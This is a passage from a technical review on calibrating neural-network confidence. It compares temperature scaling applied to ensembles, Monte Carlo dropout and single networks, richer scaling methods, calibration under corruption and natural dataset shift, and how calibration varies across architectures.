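| τ on the average | 0.46 | 0.992 | 0.77 | 1.9% |
| (Actual accuracy) | | 0.985 | 0.80 | |

The samples are overconfident, so calibrating each one lowers its confidence. This makes their average, which was already underconfident, even more so. The other two methods raise confidence because they fit τ to the average. The shared τ is less successful because when two samples predict one class and the third predicts the other, it can't raise the average confidence above 2/3, however confident each sample becomes.

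Scaling before averaging can also change the predicted class. Suppose three samples give class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. Their average is 0.57, so the prediction is A. A shared τ of 0.25 turns them into about 1.00, 0.16 and 0.16, whose average is 0.44, so the prediction becomes B. As τ gets smaller, averaging approaches a majority vote. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* still favors scaling first because this allows checks on individual members.

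### Results for deep ensembles

On the full CIFAR-100 dataset, pool-then-calibrate lowered the ECE of Rahaman and Thiery's ensemble from 5.9% to 3.4%, whereas calibrating the networks first raised it to 13.2%. Accuracy stayed at 78.4%, and the log loss improved slightly, to 0.770.

They also compared the methods on five image datasets with little training data, using ensembles of thirty networks trained with mixup. Sharing one τ across the networks worked about as well as applying τ to the averaged prediction, and both did better than fitting a separate τ for each network. The shared τ made the individual networks slightly overconfident, so that their average was nearly calibrated. Replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean gave no consistent improvement.

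They fitted τ on small held-out sets. For CIFAR-10, they held out 50 of the 1,000 available images and trained on the other 950. ECE fell from 13.9% to 3.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points over different choices of the 50 images. Accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 70.7% for an ensemble trained on all 1,000, so holding out the 50 images probably reduced accuracy slightly. Fitting τ on the training images instead didn't work, even when they augmented those images in various ways.

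Similarly, *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found that averaging made deep ensembles underconfident when forecasting El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. After temperature scaling of the averaged probabilities, the ensembles' ECEs were within the single networks' range. The correction also removed the ensembles' disadvantage in log loss and Brier score on short-range forecasts.

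Wu and Gales compared scaling before and after averaging for several architectures on CIFAR-100, with 5,000 held-out images. These are the ECEs of the ensembles:

| Network | Uncorrected | τ before averaging | τ after averaging | Six τ values after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 11.55% | 3.24% | 2.19% | 2.33% |
| DenseNet-100 | 2.54% | 2.08% | 1.83% | 1.31% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.58% | 1.62% | 1.56% | 1.71% |
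| Wide ResNet | 3.22% | 1.88% | 1.82% | 1.20% |

Scaling before averaging did far better here than in Rahaman and Thiery's experiment, although each network again had its own τ. This is probably because Wu and Gales chose those values to suit the ensemble. The single LeNets were already nearly calibrated, so calibrating each one separately would have left the ensemble's ECE close to 11.55%. When Wu and Gales calibrated the members individually, the ensembles were underconfident for every architecture they plotted. Fitting τ to the averaged prediction therefore matters more than whether τ is applied before or after averaging.

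Scaling after averaging was clearly better only for LeNet. The differences for the other networks were within the variation between runs. DenseNet-121 had little miscalibration to correct, since even a perfectly calibrated model could have a measured calibration error of about 1.2% by chance on 10,000 test images.

The last column shows results for region-specific temperatures. A single τ moves all confidences in the same direction, which works poorly if a model is overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others. So Wu and Gales divided the averaged predictions into six ranges of confidence and fitted a τ for each. This lowered ECE for DenseNet-100 and Wide ResNet but not for the other two models. The predicted class still can't change, because each input has only one τ. But an input just below the border between two ranges can end up with a higher confidence than one just above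 it.

The final average also needs correcting when its members are themselves ensembles. Wu and Gales calibrated four ensembles, one for each architecture, and combined them with weights chosen by likelihood. The combined prediction had an ECE of 2.24%, and scaling it with one more temperature τ reduced this to 1.20%.

### When a kernel-based error rises

LeNet's ECE fell sharply, but its squared kernel calibration error rose from 0.0024 to 0.0027 with scaling before averaging and to 0.0028 with scaling after. This score compares pairs of inputs with similar probability vectors and measures whether the model errs in the same direction on both. Because it covers all 100 class probabilities, τ may have corrected the top class at the expense of the others.

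Scaling after averaging lowered LeNet's log loss from 1.974 to 1.929, which supports the opposite conclusion. Temperature scaling is reversible, so the scaled probabilities contain exactly as much information about the label as the original ones. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of correction methods, argues from this that when a reversible correction improves a proper score, the gain must come from better calibration of the whole probability vector. By log loss, then, LeNet's probabilities became better calibrated overall.

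There are also reasons to doubt the kernel scores. Before correction, LeNet had the lowest kernel scores but by far the highest ECE, while DenseNet-121 had the highest kernel scores and the lowest ECE. A possible cause is the bandwidth, which Wu and Gales set from the median distance between predictions. Temperature scaling changes those distances, so the scores before and after it may not be comparable.

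For DenseNet-100, scaling after averaging lowered ECE from 2.54% to 1.83% but raised log loss from 0.670 to 0.685. By the same argument about log loss, the calibration of the whole vector got worse. Wu and Gales had chosen τ to minimise ECE rather than log loss on the held-out images. This is a good reason to fit τ by log loss even when the goal is a low ECE.

### Temperature scaling for Monte Carlo dropout

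Laves and colleagues use one shared τ inside the dropout passes:

1. Run each held-out image through the network 25 times with dropout on, and store the 25 logit vectors.
2. For a candidate τ, divide all the logits by τ, apply the softmax to each vector and average the 25 results.
3. Compute the log loss of these averages over the 5,000 held-out images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to find the τ with the lowest log loss, and use it for all later predictions.

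This leaves each pass's predicted class unchanged, but it can change the class with the highest average, as in the example above. Accuracy can therefore change, although they say it does not. The effect should be small in practice. In Wu and Gales's ensembles, scaling before averaging changed accuracy by at most 0.04 points.

Laves and colleagues also fitted a τ for the same networks with dropout off, which allows a comparison of corrected predictions with and without sampling:

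| Network and dataset | ECE, dropout off, uncorrected | ECE, dropout off, corrected | ECE, 25 passes, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8.95% | 1.40% | 0.47% |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 29.63% | 3.50% | 1.92% |
| DenseNet-169, CIFAR-100 | 30.62% | 6.10% | 2.89% |

For ResNet-101, temperature scaling alone removed 26 points of error, and adding dropout removed another 1.6. Dropout alone removed only 5. The temperature-scaled dropout predictions had the lowest ECE for all three networks, but the paper reports only one value for each, so it is unclear how much of the difference would remain if the networks were retrained.

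A single τ applied to the average adjusts all predictions with the same averaged probabilities in the same way, whether or not the samples agreed. *JUCAL* applies one τ to every member of an ensemble, as Laves and colleagues do, and adds a second constant that adjusts how far the members' logits spread around their mean. It can therefore change its confidence by different amounts depending on whether the members agree.

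### Corrections with more parameters

A single τ treats all classes alike, so it can't correct a model that is overconfident about cats and underconfident about dogs. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, for a total of 2K parameters with K classes. Matrix scaling lets every class's logit affect every other class's and has K(K + 1) parameters, or 10,100 for CIFAR-100. Both can change the predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes the predicted class.

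With 5,000 held-out images, matrix scaling on CIFAR-100 fits about two parameters per image, so it overfits badly. To counter this, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, first fit a single τ, then fit a matrix of departures from it, penalising large departures. The penalty weakens as the held-out set grows, so the method stays close to a single τ when data are scarce.

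*CalArena*, from May 2026, is the broadest test of such methods so far, with nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. These are its average results over 20 image experiments, where a negative reduction means that the score got worse:

| Correction | Numbers to fit with 100 classes | Reduction in Brier score | Reduction in ECE | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single τ | 1 | 0.041 | 8.6 points | 0 |
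| Vector scaling | 200 | 0.048 | 8.5 points | +0.6 points |
| Matrix scaling | 10,100 | −0.101 | −4.2 points | −4.4 points |
| Structured matrix scaling | 10,100 | 0.052 | 8.9 points | +0.8 points |

Structured matrix scaling improved the Brier score by about a quarter more than a single τ did, but ECE by only 0.3 points more. Its advantage is mostly in accuracy and in the probabilities of classes other than the top one. A single τ is nearly as good for someone who uses only the top class and its confidence.

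The advantage also depends on the network. In the 2025 experiments on CIFAR-100, a single τ lowered the log loss of a 110-layer network by 0.602 and structured matrix scaling lowered it by 0.608, while plain matrix scaling raised it by 35. For LeNet, a single τ lowered the log loss by 0.134 and structured matrix scaling lowered it by 0.273. A full matrix for ImageNet would need about a million numbers, and *CalArena* doesn't test one. The best method it tests on ImageNet mixes the original prediction, the temperature-scaled prediction and a uniform guess. This reduced the Brier score by 0.0042, compared with 0.0032 for a single τ.

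*CalArena* also shows that ranking corrections by ECE can be misleading. In 832 two-class tabular experiments, sorting predictions into ten bins with equal numbers of predictions and replacing each probability with the observed frequency in its bin reduced ECE more than any other method but gave the worst Brier score. This binning merged predictions that the original model had correctly distinguished.

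The image benchmark covers ordinary networks, not averages over weight samples, so its rankings might not carry over exactly. The same corrections can still be applied to averaged predictions, because *CalArena* fits every method to probabilities and doesn't need logits. For networks whose logits were available, fitting to logits was never significantly better than fitting to probabilities.

Fitting a single τ requires little held-out data. If a two-class model always gives the same confidence, fitting τ sets that confidence to the observed accuracy. At an accuracy of 80%, the fitted confidence has a standard error of √(0.16/n), which is 5.7 points with 50 held-out images, 1.8 points with 500 and 0.6 points with 5,000. A few hundred images are therefore enough to correct an error of ten points, and a few thousand to correct an error of two. Vector and matrix scaling fit parameters for every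 class, so they need many examples per class. Rahaman and Thiery found that, with 50 to 500 held-out images, both methods overfitted and had no significant advantage over a single τ.

### Whether a corrected ordinary network makes sampling unnecessary

If sampling and a single τ can both improve calibration, temperature scaling might be enough without sampling, since it needs only one forward pass per input.

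If the only goal is confidence that matches accuracy, an ordinary network corrected with temperature scaling is usually enough for test data like the training data. The networks in Sharma's brain-tumour study were underconfident. With dropout off, temperature scaling with an average τ of 0.62 reduced their ECE from about 7% to between 1.6% and 2.0%. Averaging 20 dropout passes without temperature scaling left the ECE at 7.0% to 7.4%. These figures support only temperature scaling, although Sharma writes that either method restores calibration. On CIFAR-100, Rahaman and Thiery's corrected single networks had an ECE of 2.1%, compared with 3.4% for their corrected ensemble.

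Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, make a stronger claim for networks without sampling. Their method compares an image's features with a learned prototype for each class and then applies temperature scaling. They report an ECE of 1.0%, compared with 4.4% to 10.2% for alternatives that include dropout, SWAG and ensembles. This is weak evidence against sampling, because the alternatives may not have been well tuned. They also include ordinary temperature scaling, and its ECE of at least 4.4% is surprisingly high on CIFAR-10, where Laves and colleagues reached 1.4% with an 18-layer network.

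Sampling has a much stronger case when accuracy and the quality of the probabilities also matter. On CIFAR-100, the corrected ensemble was 7.6 points more accurate than the corrected single networks and had a much lower log loss. No choice of τ could close that gap, because temperature scaling can't improve a network's ability to distinguish classes. An ensemble is therefore worth the extra computation on familiar data mainly because it is a better classifier, though it still needs its own τ.

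The case for dropout is weaker, because its passes all come from one trained network and it lowered ECE by between 0.9 and 3.2 points relative to a corrected ordinary network in experiments by Laves and colleagues. That may justify 25 passes where errors have serious consequences, or where someone also wants to know how much the samples disagree. All of this assumes that the held-out data resemble the inputs the model will receive in use, because a τ fitted on familiar data can fail on unfamiliar data.

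## Calibration on data unlike the training data

A network that is well calibrated on held-out data can become badly overconfident when its inputs change, because its confidence may not fall as far as its accuracy. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, tested an ordinary 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 images and on heavily corrupted versions of them. Its accuracy fell by 23.6 points, from 92.5% to 68.9%, but its mean confidence fell by only 6.4 points, from 97.0% to 90.6%. A temperature τ that suits the clean images can't remove the extra overconfidence on the corrupted ones.

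Inputs can differ from the training data in several ways. Corruption, such as blur or sensor noise, changes an image but not its label. Natural shift comes from using a model in a new setting, such as in a hospital with a different scanner or on reviews by new customers. In both cases every input still belongs to one of the known classes, so calibration keeps its usual meaning. But if a network that sorts animals and vehicles receives a picture of a house number, none of its answers can be right, so calibration in the ordinary sense is undefined.

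### Eighty corrupted test sets

Ovadia and colleagues published the founding benchmark in 2019. They trained 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ones on ImageNet, then tested them on 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Their deep ensembles had ten networks, and dropout and variational inference averaged 128 samples. They fitted τ for an ordinary network on uncorrupted held-out images. These are the quartiles of ECE over all the corrupted test sets, in percent:

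| Method | CIFAR-10, lower | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper | ImageNet, lower | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Ordinary network with τ | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 6.9 | 13.6 | 29.2 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
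| Variational inference | 2.9 | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – | – |
| Variational, last layer only | 5.8 | 13.5 | 27.5 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling has about the same lower quartile of ECE as the ensemble but a much higher upper quartile. It calibrated the network well under mild corruption but poorly under stronger corruption, though it still beat no correction at every quartile on both image datasets. It made calibration worse on a third dataset, of clicks on online advertisements, where the median ECE rose from 9.7% for the ordinary network to 11.3% after temperature scaling. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift in that dataset by replacing some of the input categories with random ones.

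The ensemble's advantage on images was not simply due to its size, since ordinary and dropout networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium or strong corruption. Most of the gain came from the first five networks, although adding more, up to 50, still helped slightly. On the advertising data, the ensemble's median ECE was no better than the ordinary network's, at 10.0%, but the ensemble had the best Brier score.

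On ImageNet, dropout had a better ECE than the ordinary network, meaning its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, but its probabilities were worse overall, with a median Brier score of 0.754 compared with 0.733. Sampling only the last layer gave little or no benefit on CIFAR-10, perhaps because all the samples then share the same features, so a corruption that distorts those features affects every sample in the same way.

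### Inputs of no known class

When an input belongs to none of the training classes, researchers can only check whether confidence is lower than on familiar inputs. Ovadia and colleagues used images of letters to test networks trained on handwritten digits, and most methods still gave confident predictions.

Researchers have also mixed known and unknown inputs and measured accuracy among the confident predictions, so that confident predictions on unknown inputs count as errors. In one test, classifiers trained on DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria also received sequences from 60 other classes. The ensemble did best, but even its predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right less than 65% of the time. This figure applies only to the mixture tested, because it depends on the share of unknown inputs, which the researchers choose.

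Rahaman and Thiery measured how much higher the median entropy was on unfamiliar classes from CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The difference was 0.36 for an ensemble and 0.52 after temperature scaling of its averaged prediction. They count the larger difference as better detection, but temperature scaling can stretch the range of entropies without separating the two groups any better. With two classes, it doesn't change the order of the entropies. A measure based on ranks would be more convincing.

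### Signed gaps at increasing strengths

Seligmann and colleagues report signed gaps separately for each strength of corruption on CIFAR-10. The table gives them in percentage points:

| Method | Clean | Strength 1 | Strength 3 | Strength 5 | Accuracy at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | −4.5 | −8.0 | −12.8 | −21.7 | 68.9% |
| Variational inference | −4.6 | −8.3 | −15.4 | −26.8 | 58.4% |
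| Monte Carlo dropout | +0.7 | −0.4 | −4.7 | −14.1 | 62.9% |
| SWAG | +4.2 | +4.7 | +3.1 | −1.2 | 69.6% |
| Deep ensemble | +0.3 | −0.3 | −2.7 | −7.5 | 73.3% |
| Ensemble of SWAG models | +9.9 | +11.7 | +11.7 | +8.2 | 72.8% |

Every method shifted towards overconfidence between clean images and the strongest corruption (strength 5). SWAG ended up almost calibrated, partly because it was underconfident on clean images. Dropout and the deep ensemble were the best calibrated on clean images, but both were clearly overconfident at strength 5.

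The calibration of the ensemble of SWAG models barely changed, because its confidence fell almost as much as its accuracy. The ensemble was underconfident throughout, but its log loss at strength 5 was 0.84, lower than the 0.93 of a single SWAG model and the 0.94 of the deep ensemble.

### Shifts from real applications

Artificial corruption may be a poor guide to what happens in use, so Seligmann and colleagues also tested the methods on six datasets from WILDS, a collection of tasks with natural shifts:

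| Dataset | Task | What is new in the test data | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Identify animals in camera-trap photographs | Camera locations | ResNet-50 |
| FMoW | Classify land use in satellite images | Years | DenseNet-121 |
| RxRx1 | Identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments cells received | Laboratory batches | ResNet-50 |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Scores for separate demographic groups | DistilBERT |
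| Amazon | Predict star ratings from reviews | Reviewers | DistilBERT |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | Scores for separate urban and rural areas | ResNet-18 |

For every dataset except PovertyMap, pretrained networks were trained further on the new task (fine-tuning). The table gives the signed gaps on the shifted classification data, in percentage points. The CivilComments column is for the group on which each model was least accurate.

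| Method | iWildCam | FMoW | RxRx1 | CivilComments | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | −14.0 | −35.3 | −26.2 | −35.3 | −6.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −13.8 | −34.9 | −28.8 | −41.7 | −1.9 |
| SWAG | −11.7 | −32.7 | −30.1 | −18.4 | +3.1 |
| Variational, last layer | −9.3 | −29.3 | −4.5 | −36.1 | −15.4 |
| Laplace, last layer | −5.2 | −44.9 | −9.9 | −34.7 | −6.7 |
| Deep ensemble | −1.5 | −12.8 | −6.1 | −34.9 | −5.8 |

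On the three image tasks, the ensemble removed most of the overconfidence, while dropout removed almost none. The ordinary network was already overconfident on familiar test data, with signed gaps of −10.4 points for iWildCam, −23.2 for RxRx1 and −4.9 for Amazon, and the shift added only two to four points. Reporting only the shifted score therefore makes it easy to attribute this existing overconfidence to the new cameras or laboratories.

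Ensembling failed on the two text tasks. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members stayed too similar because they all started from the same pretrained weights. That can't be the whole explanation, since the image ensembles also started from shared pretrained weights and worked well. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, so the failure may be specific to that network.

Dropout lowered accuracy for the worst group on CivilComments from 42.0% to 32.6%. Smaller dropout rates did less harm, but none beat the ordinary network. Averages over all comments would have hidden the problem, because the ordinary network's overall signed gap was only −1.2 points.

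The Laplace approximation did well on iWildCam but poorly on FMoW, where its accuracy was 37.1% and the ordinary network's was 51.8%. Using 100 samples instead of 10 made no difference on FMoW. On RxRx1, it raised the Laplace approximation's accuracy from 1.0% to 6.1%, still below the ordinary network's 8.3%. Variational inference also classified poorly on RxRx1. One version had an ECE of 0.9%, but only because its confidence was nearly as low as its accuracy, which was 0.3%.

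For regression on PovertyMap, every method gave intervals that were too narrow. The average gap between intended and actual coverage was 38 points for the ordinary network and 28 for the ensemble. A variational method with several components had the smallest gap, at 21 points.

### When an ensemble is less well calibrated under shift

Ensembles can also be worse calibrated than their members under shift. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with added Gaussian noise:

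| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 59.4% | 6.57% | 1.237 |
| Ensemble | 64.6% | 15.13% | 1.145 |
| Ensemble, τ applied to the average | 64.6% | 1.65% | 1.059 |

This result is consistent with the earlier benchmark, whose networks were overconfident under shift. Mixup had already made these networks underconfident, and the noise was mild, lowering the ensemble's accuracy by only six points. If the ensemble was underconfident at every level, as seems likely, its mean confidence fell by about seven points. Confidence and accuracy fell together, so a τ fitted on clean images still worked.

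Under stronger shifts, calibrating networks before averaging their predictions can work better than calibrating the average. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks with natural shifts, including new scanners, hospitals and tissue stains, and averaged the predictions of random groups of three. Calibrating each network first consistently gave a lower ECE on the shifted data, although applying τ after averaging tended to give a lower ECE on familiar data.

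A likely reason is that calibrating the members before averaging leaves their average underconfident, which offsets some of the overconfidence caused by the shift. Suppose an ensemble is right on 80% of familiar images, and its mean confidence is 80% when scaled after averaging but 70% when scaled before. At a new hospital, accuracy falls by 15 points and confidence falls by 5 in both versions. The ensemble scaled after averaging is now overconfident by 10 points, while the one scaled before is calibrated. With a smaller shift, scaling before averaging would still leave the ensemble underconfident. Its advantage therefore depends on the size of the shift, which nobody knows in advance.

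The same reasoning may explain another of their results. Adding a few unrelated photographs of textures to the data for fitting τ made single networks better calibrated under shift, but often worse calibrated on familiar data. It often made ensembles worse calibrated on both shifted and familiar data. Averaging had already lowered the ensembles' confidence, and adding the textures probably lowered it too far.

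A more dependable remedy is to label some data from the new setting and refit τ. If the shift mainly changes the overall level of confidence, a few hundred labeled examples would correct most of the error, as they do on data like the training data.

### Weights that the training data leave undetermined

Exact Bayesian averaging can itself be inaccurate under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels does not. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues followed up the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo experiments in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). They traced the poor accuracy of exact averaging on corrupted images to weights that the training data don't determine.

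In the standard dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, which means that their value is 0. A unit in the first layer receives the sum

z = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ + b,

where xᵢ is the value of pixel i, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. If pixel k is 0 in every training image, wₖ never affects a prediction and the likelihood doesn't depend on it. With a prior that treats wₖ as independent of the other weights, Bayes' rule then gives

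p(wₖ | D) = p(wₖ).

Every posterior sample therefore contains a random draw from the prior for this weight. The draw has no effect while the pixel stays black. But if noise gives 100 such pixels values of about 0.5, they add a random term to z whose standard deviation is √(100 × 0.25) = 5 times the prior's. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes these weights to zero, so noise in those pixels doesn't affect z.

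The problem extends to any linear relation that holds throughout the training data. If two pixels always have the same value x, they contribute x(w₁ + w₂). The data determine the sum of the weights, but the difference between the weights keeps its prior spread and affects the prediction when the pixels differ. In convolutional networks, the same happens with linear relations that hold within every small patch of the image.

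Izmailov and colleagues added noise to images of digits along chosen directions. The Bayesian network did much worse when the noise was along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, but the ordinary network did not. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. In the worst case they report for CIFAR-10, the Bayesian network was 44% accurate on strongly pixelated images, compared with 69% for an ordinary network.

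Common approximations avoid the problem because they stay close to ordinary training. A deep ensemble averages networks in which training has pushed the useless weights towards zero. In Monte Carlo dropout, a weight trained to zero stays at zero in every pass. For exact sampling, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs barely vary. This prior made the Bayesian network much more robust, though it was still less accurate than an ordinary network on images with altered contrast.

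This mechanism explains lost accuracy better than it explains overconfidence. The undetermined weights differ from sample to sample, so the samples' predictions should differ on inputs unlike the training data, and the averaged confidence should fall. Seligmann and colleagues' results fit this. At the strongest corruption of CIFAR-10, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was less accurate than their ordinary network (59.2% against 68.9%) but had a much lower ECE (5.5% against 21.7%) and a better log loss (1.23 against 1.49). The comparison is rough because the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo networks were trained without data augmentation and the ordinary one was probably trained with it.

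### Large pretrained models

Pretraining on large, varied image collections often improves calibration under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues found that networks fine-tuned from pretrained models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. A check on model size suggested that the improvement came from pretraining rather than size. Ensembles of these networks gave the best calibration overall.

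Some recent pretrained networks also start out underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three of them with three older designs on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 3.8%. As corruption got stronger, the older networks' ECE rose but the newer ones' fell, because growing overconfidence cancelled their initial underconfidence.

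A correction fitted on clean images can therefore worsen calibration on corrupted ones. For EVA, another of the newer networks, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 1.8 points at corruption strength 4 and by 3.4 points at strength 5, because it removed the underconfidence that would have offset the effect of the shift. After fine-tuning on photographs of skin lesions, even the newer networks had higher ECE as corruption increased. Low ECE on corrupted ImageNet is thus weak evidence that a pretrained model will be well calibrated in a specialised application.

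Results on satellite images are more discouraging. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) compared 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of features. They left each encoder unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its output. On two datasets of ordinary colour images, encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures had an ECE of 2.3% on clean data, and those pretrained on everyday photographs had an ECE of 2.4%. Under simulated cloud at the third level of severity, ECE rose to 44% for the first group and 25% for the second.

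The features from the satellite encoders changed less under corruption but lost just as much information about the label. This would explain the overconfidence, since a classifier that receives nearly the same features will produce nearly the same confidence. Neither temperature scaling nor deep ensembles could counteract the damage. The ensembles could help little if all their members relied on the same unchanged encoder. Replacing the small classifier with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty can increase far from the training data, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

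Under the heaviest cloud, mean accuracy across the encoders was 15%, but confidence stayed so high that a rule for withholding uncertain predictions withheld almost none. If a new scanner had the same effect on a hospital's network, and the hospital sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor, most of the errors would never reach the doctor.

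## Comparing calibration across architectures and datasets

The best-known studies reach opposite conclusions about which network designs tend to be well calibrated. Most published tables can't resolve the disagreement because the networks in them differ in several ways at once.

### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

Guo and colleagues varied the depth and width of residual networks separately on CIFAR-100. They varied depth with the width fixed at 64 filters per layer, and width with the depth fixed at 14 layers. ECE grew substantially as either increased.

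They also trained a 6-layer network with and without batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a steady range during training. Batch normalisation made the network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, at both high and low learning rates. They then varied weight decay in a 110-layer network. Calibration kept improving as weight decay increased, well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

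Guo and colleagues base their explanation on the log loss that training minimises. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident, and a larger network can become even more confident. They say that they can't claim causality.

Their results before and after temperature scaling suggest that these design choices mostly affect the overall level of confidence. These are the ECEs on CIFAR-100:

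| Network | Uncorrected | With fitted τ |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | 10.37% | 1.18% |
| ResNet, 110 layers, stochastic depth in training | 12.67% | 0.96% |
| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 15.0% | 2.32% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |

LeNet falls from first to fourth, and the plain 110-layer ResNet rises from last to third. The corrected scores are close to the level that chance alone produces on 10,000 images, so their exact order means little. But the large differences in the first column, which made modern networks look inherently badly calibrated, mostly disappear after correction.

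### Newer image models

Four years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families, where a family is one design in several sizes. The three families that stood out were vision transformers, MLP-Mixer and BiT. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them with the attention mechanism used in language models. MLP-Mixer uses only fully connected layers, and BiT consists of large residual networks. All three were trained on large labelled image collections before fine-tuning on ImageNet.

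Minderer and colleagues fitted τ on 20% of the ImageNet validation images and measured ECE on the other 40,000. Before any correction, the three families were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks, including those of Guo and colleagues. After temperature scaling, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer were still better calibrated than the older networks, but BiT no longer appeared to be. A 50-layer BiT network had an ECE of 1.85%, about the same as the 1.86% that Guo and colleagues reported for a 152-layer ResNet, though the two studies used different numbers of bins.

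The old pattern persisted within families, but it was weaker. After temperature scaling, the larger models in most families had a slightly higher ECE and a lower error rate than the smaller ones. On strongly corrupted images, the larger models were usually better calibrated.

More pretraining data made BiT networks more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration:

| Pretraining images | ECE with fitted τ, BiT-R50x1 | ECE with fitted τ, BiT-R101x3 |
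|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 1.85% | 2.72% |
| 12.8 million | 1.82% | 3.11% |
| 300 million | 1.85% | 2.36% |

Minderer and colleagues found that neither size nor pretraining fully explained the differences in calibration between model families. They concluded that architecture is probably a major factor, and speculated that omitting convolutions improves calibration. The evidence for this speculation is thin, because the families also differ in training and no experiment in the study changes only the architecture.

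Later work has not produced a simpler rule. Hekler and colleagues found that ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, was worse calibrated on ImageNet than an older vision transformer because it was underconfident. Roschewitz and colleagues found that pretraining did improve calibration on tasks that included medical images. The results may differ because ImageNet's training set is already large, so extra images add less.

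Architecture matters for sampling because it largely determines whether individual weight samples are overconfident or underconfident before they are averaged. Wu and Gales's ensembles were better calibrated than their members with DenseNet-100 but worse with LeNet. Testing sampling methods on only one of these networks would have been misleading about the other.

### What a table of raw ECEs leaves out

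The number of bins can reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and calibration. When Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against error rate for many BiT networks after temperature scaling, the points lay close to a straight line that sloped up or down depending on the number of bins. Chance gaps between accuracy and confidence are larger for less accurate models, and using more bins increases them. With enough bins, the less accurate models therefore look worse calibrated even if they are not.

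They checked their ranking of families with the log loss and the Brier score, which need no bins. To account for accuracy, which strongly affects both scores, they also linearly regressed each score on the error rate and compared the residuals. The families kept largely the same relative positions, which supports the ranking better than ECE alone does.

A difference in ECE can also be too small to matter beside a difference in accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT networks, one of which had an error rate 8 points lower than the other but an ECE 0.9 points higher. They calculated the total penalty for a user who receives a fixed penalty for declining a prediction and a larger one for a mistake. The more accurate network had the lower total as long as the user declined no more than 70% of the predictions. Ranking the networks by ECE would have picked the wrong one in those cases,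 though other users may face different penalties.

A low ECE on an easy dataset is unremarkable, because overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.44% on house numbers, with an error rate of 1.98%, and 0.85% on Reuters news articles, with an error rate of 2.97%. On two harder tasks, they fine-tuned 50-layer ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, and the ECE was 9.19% for identifying bird species but 4.3% for identifying car models.

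### Log-likelihood after temperature scaling

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that even the log-likelihood can give an arbitrary ranking if each model keeps whatever confidence level training happened to produce. Suppose two models each sort images into two classes:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Log loss | Log loss with fitted τ |
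|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.325 |
| B | 80% | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Model B has the better log loss at first, but only because model A is so overconfident. Temperature scaling lowers A's confidence to 0.9, and A then wins clearly. Since anyone could make this correction with a little held-out data, Ashukha and colleagues recommend comparing models after it. They call the result the calibrated log-likelihood:

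calibrated log-likelihood = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, τ*)

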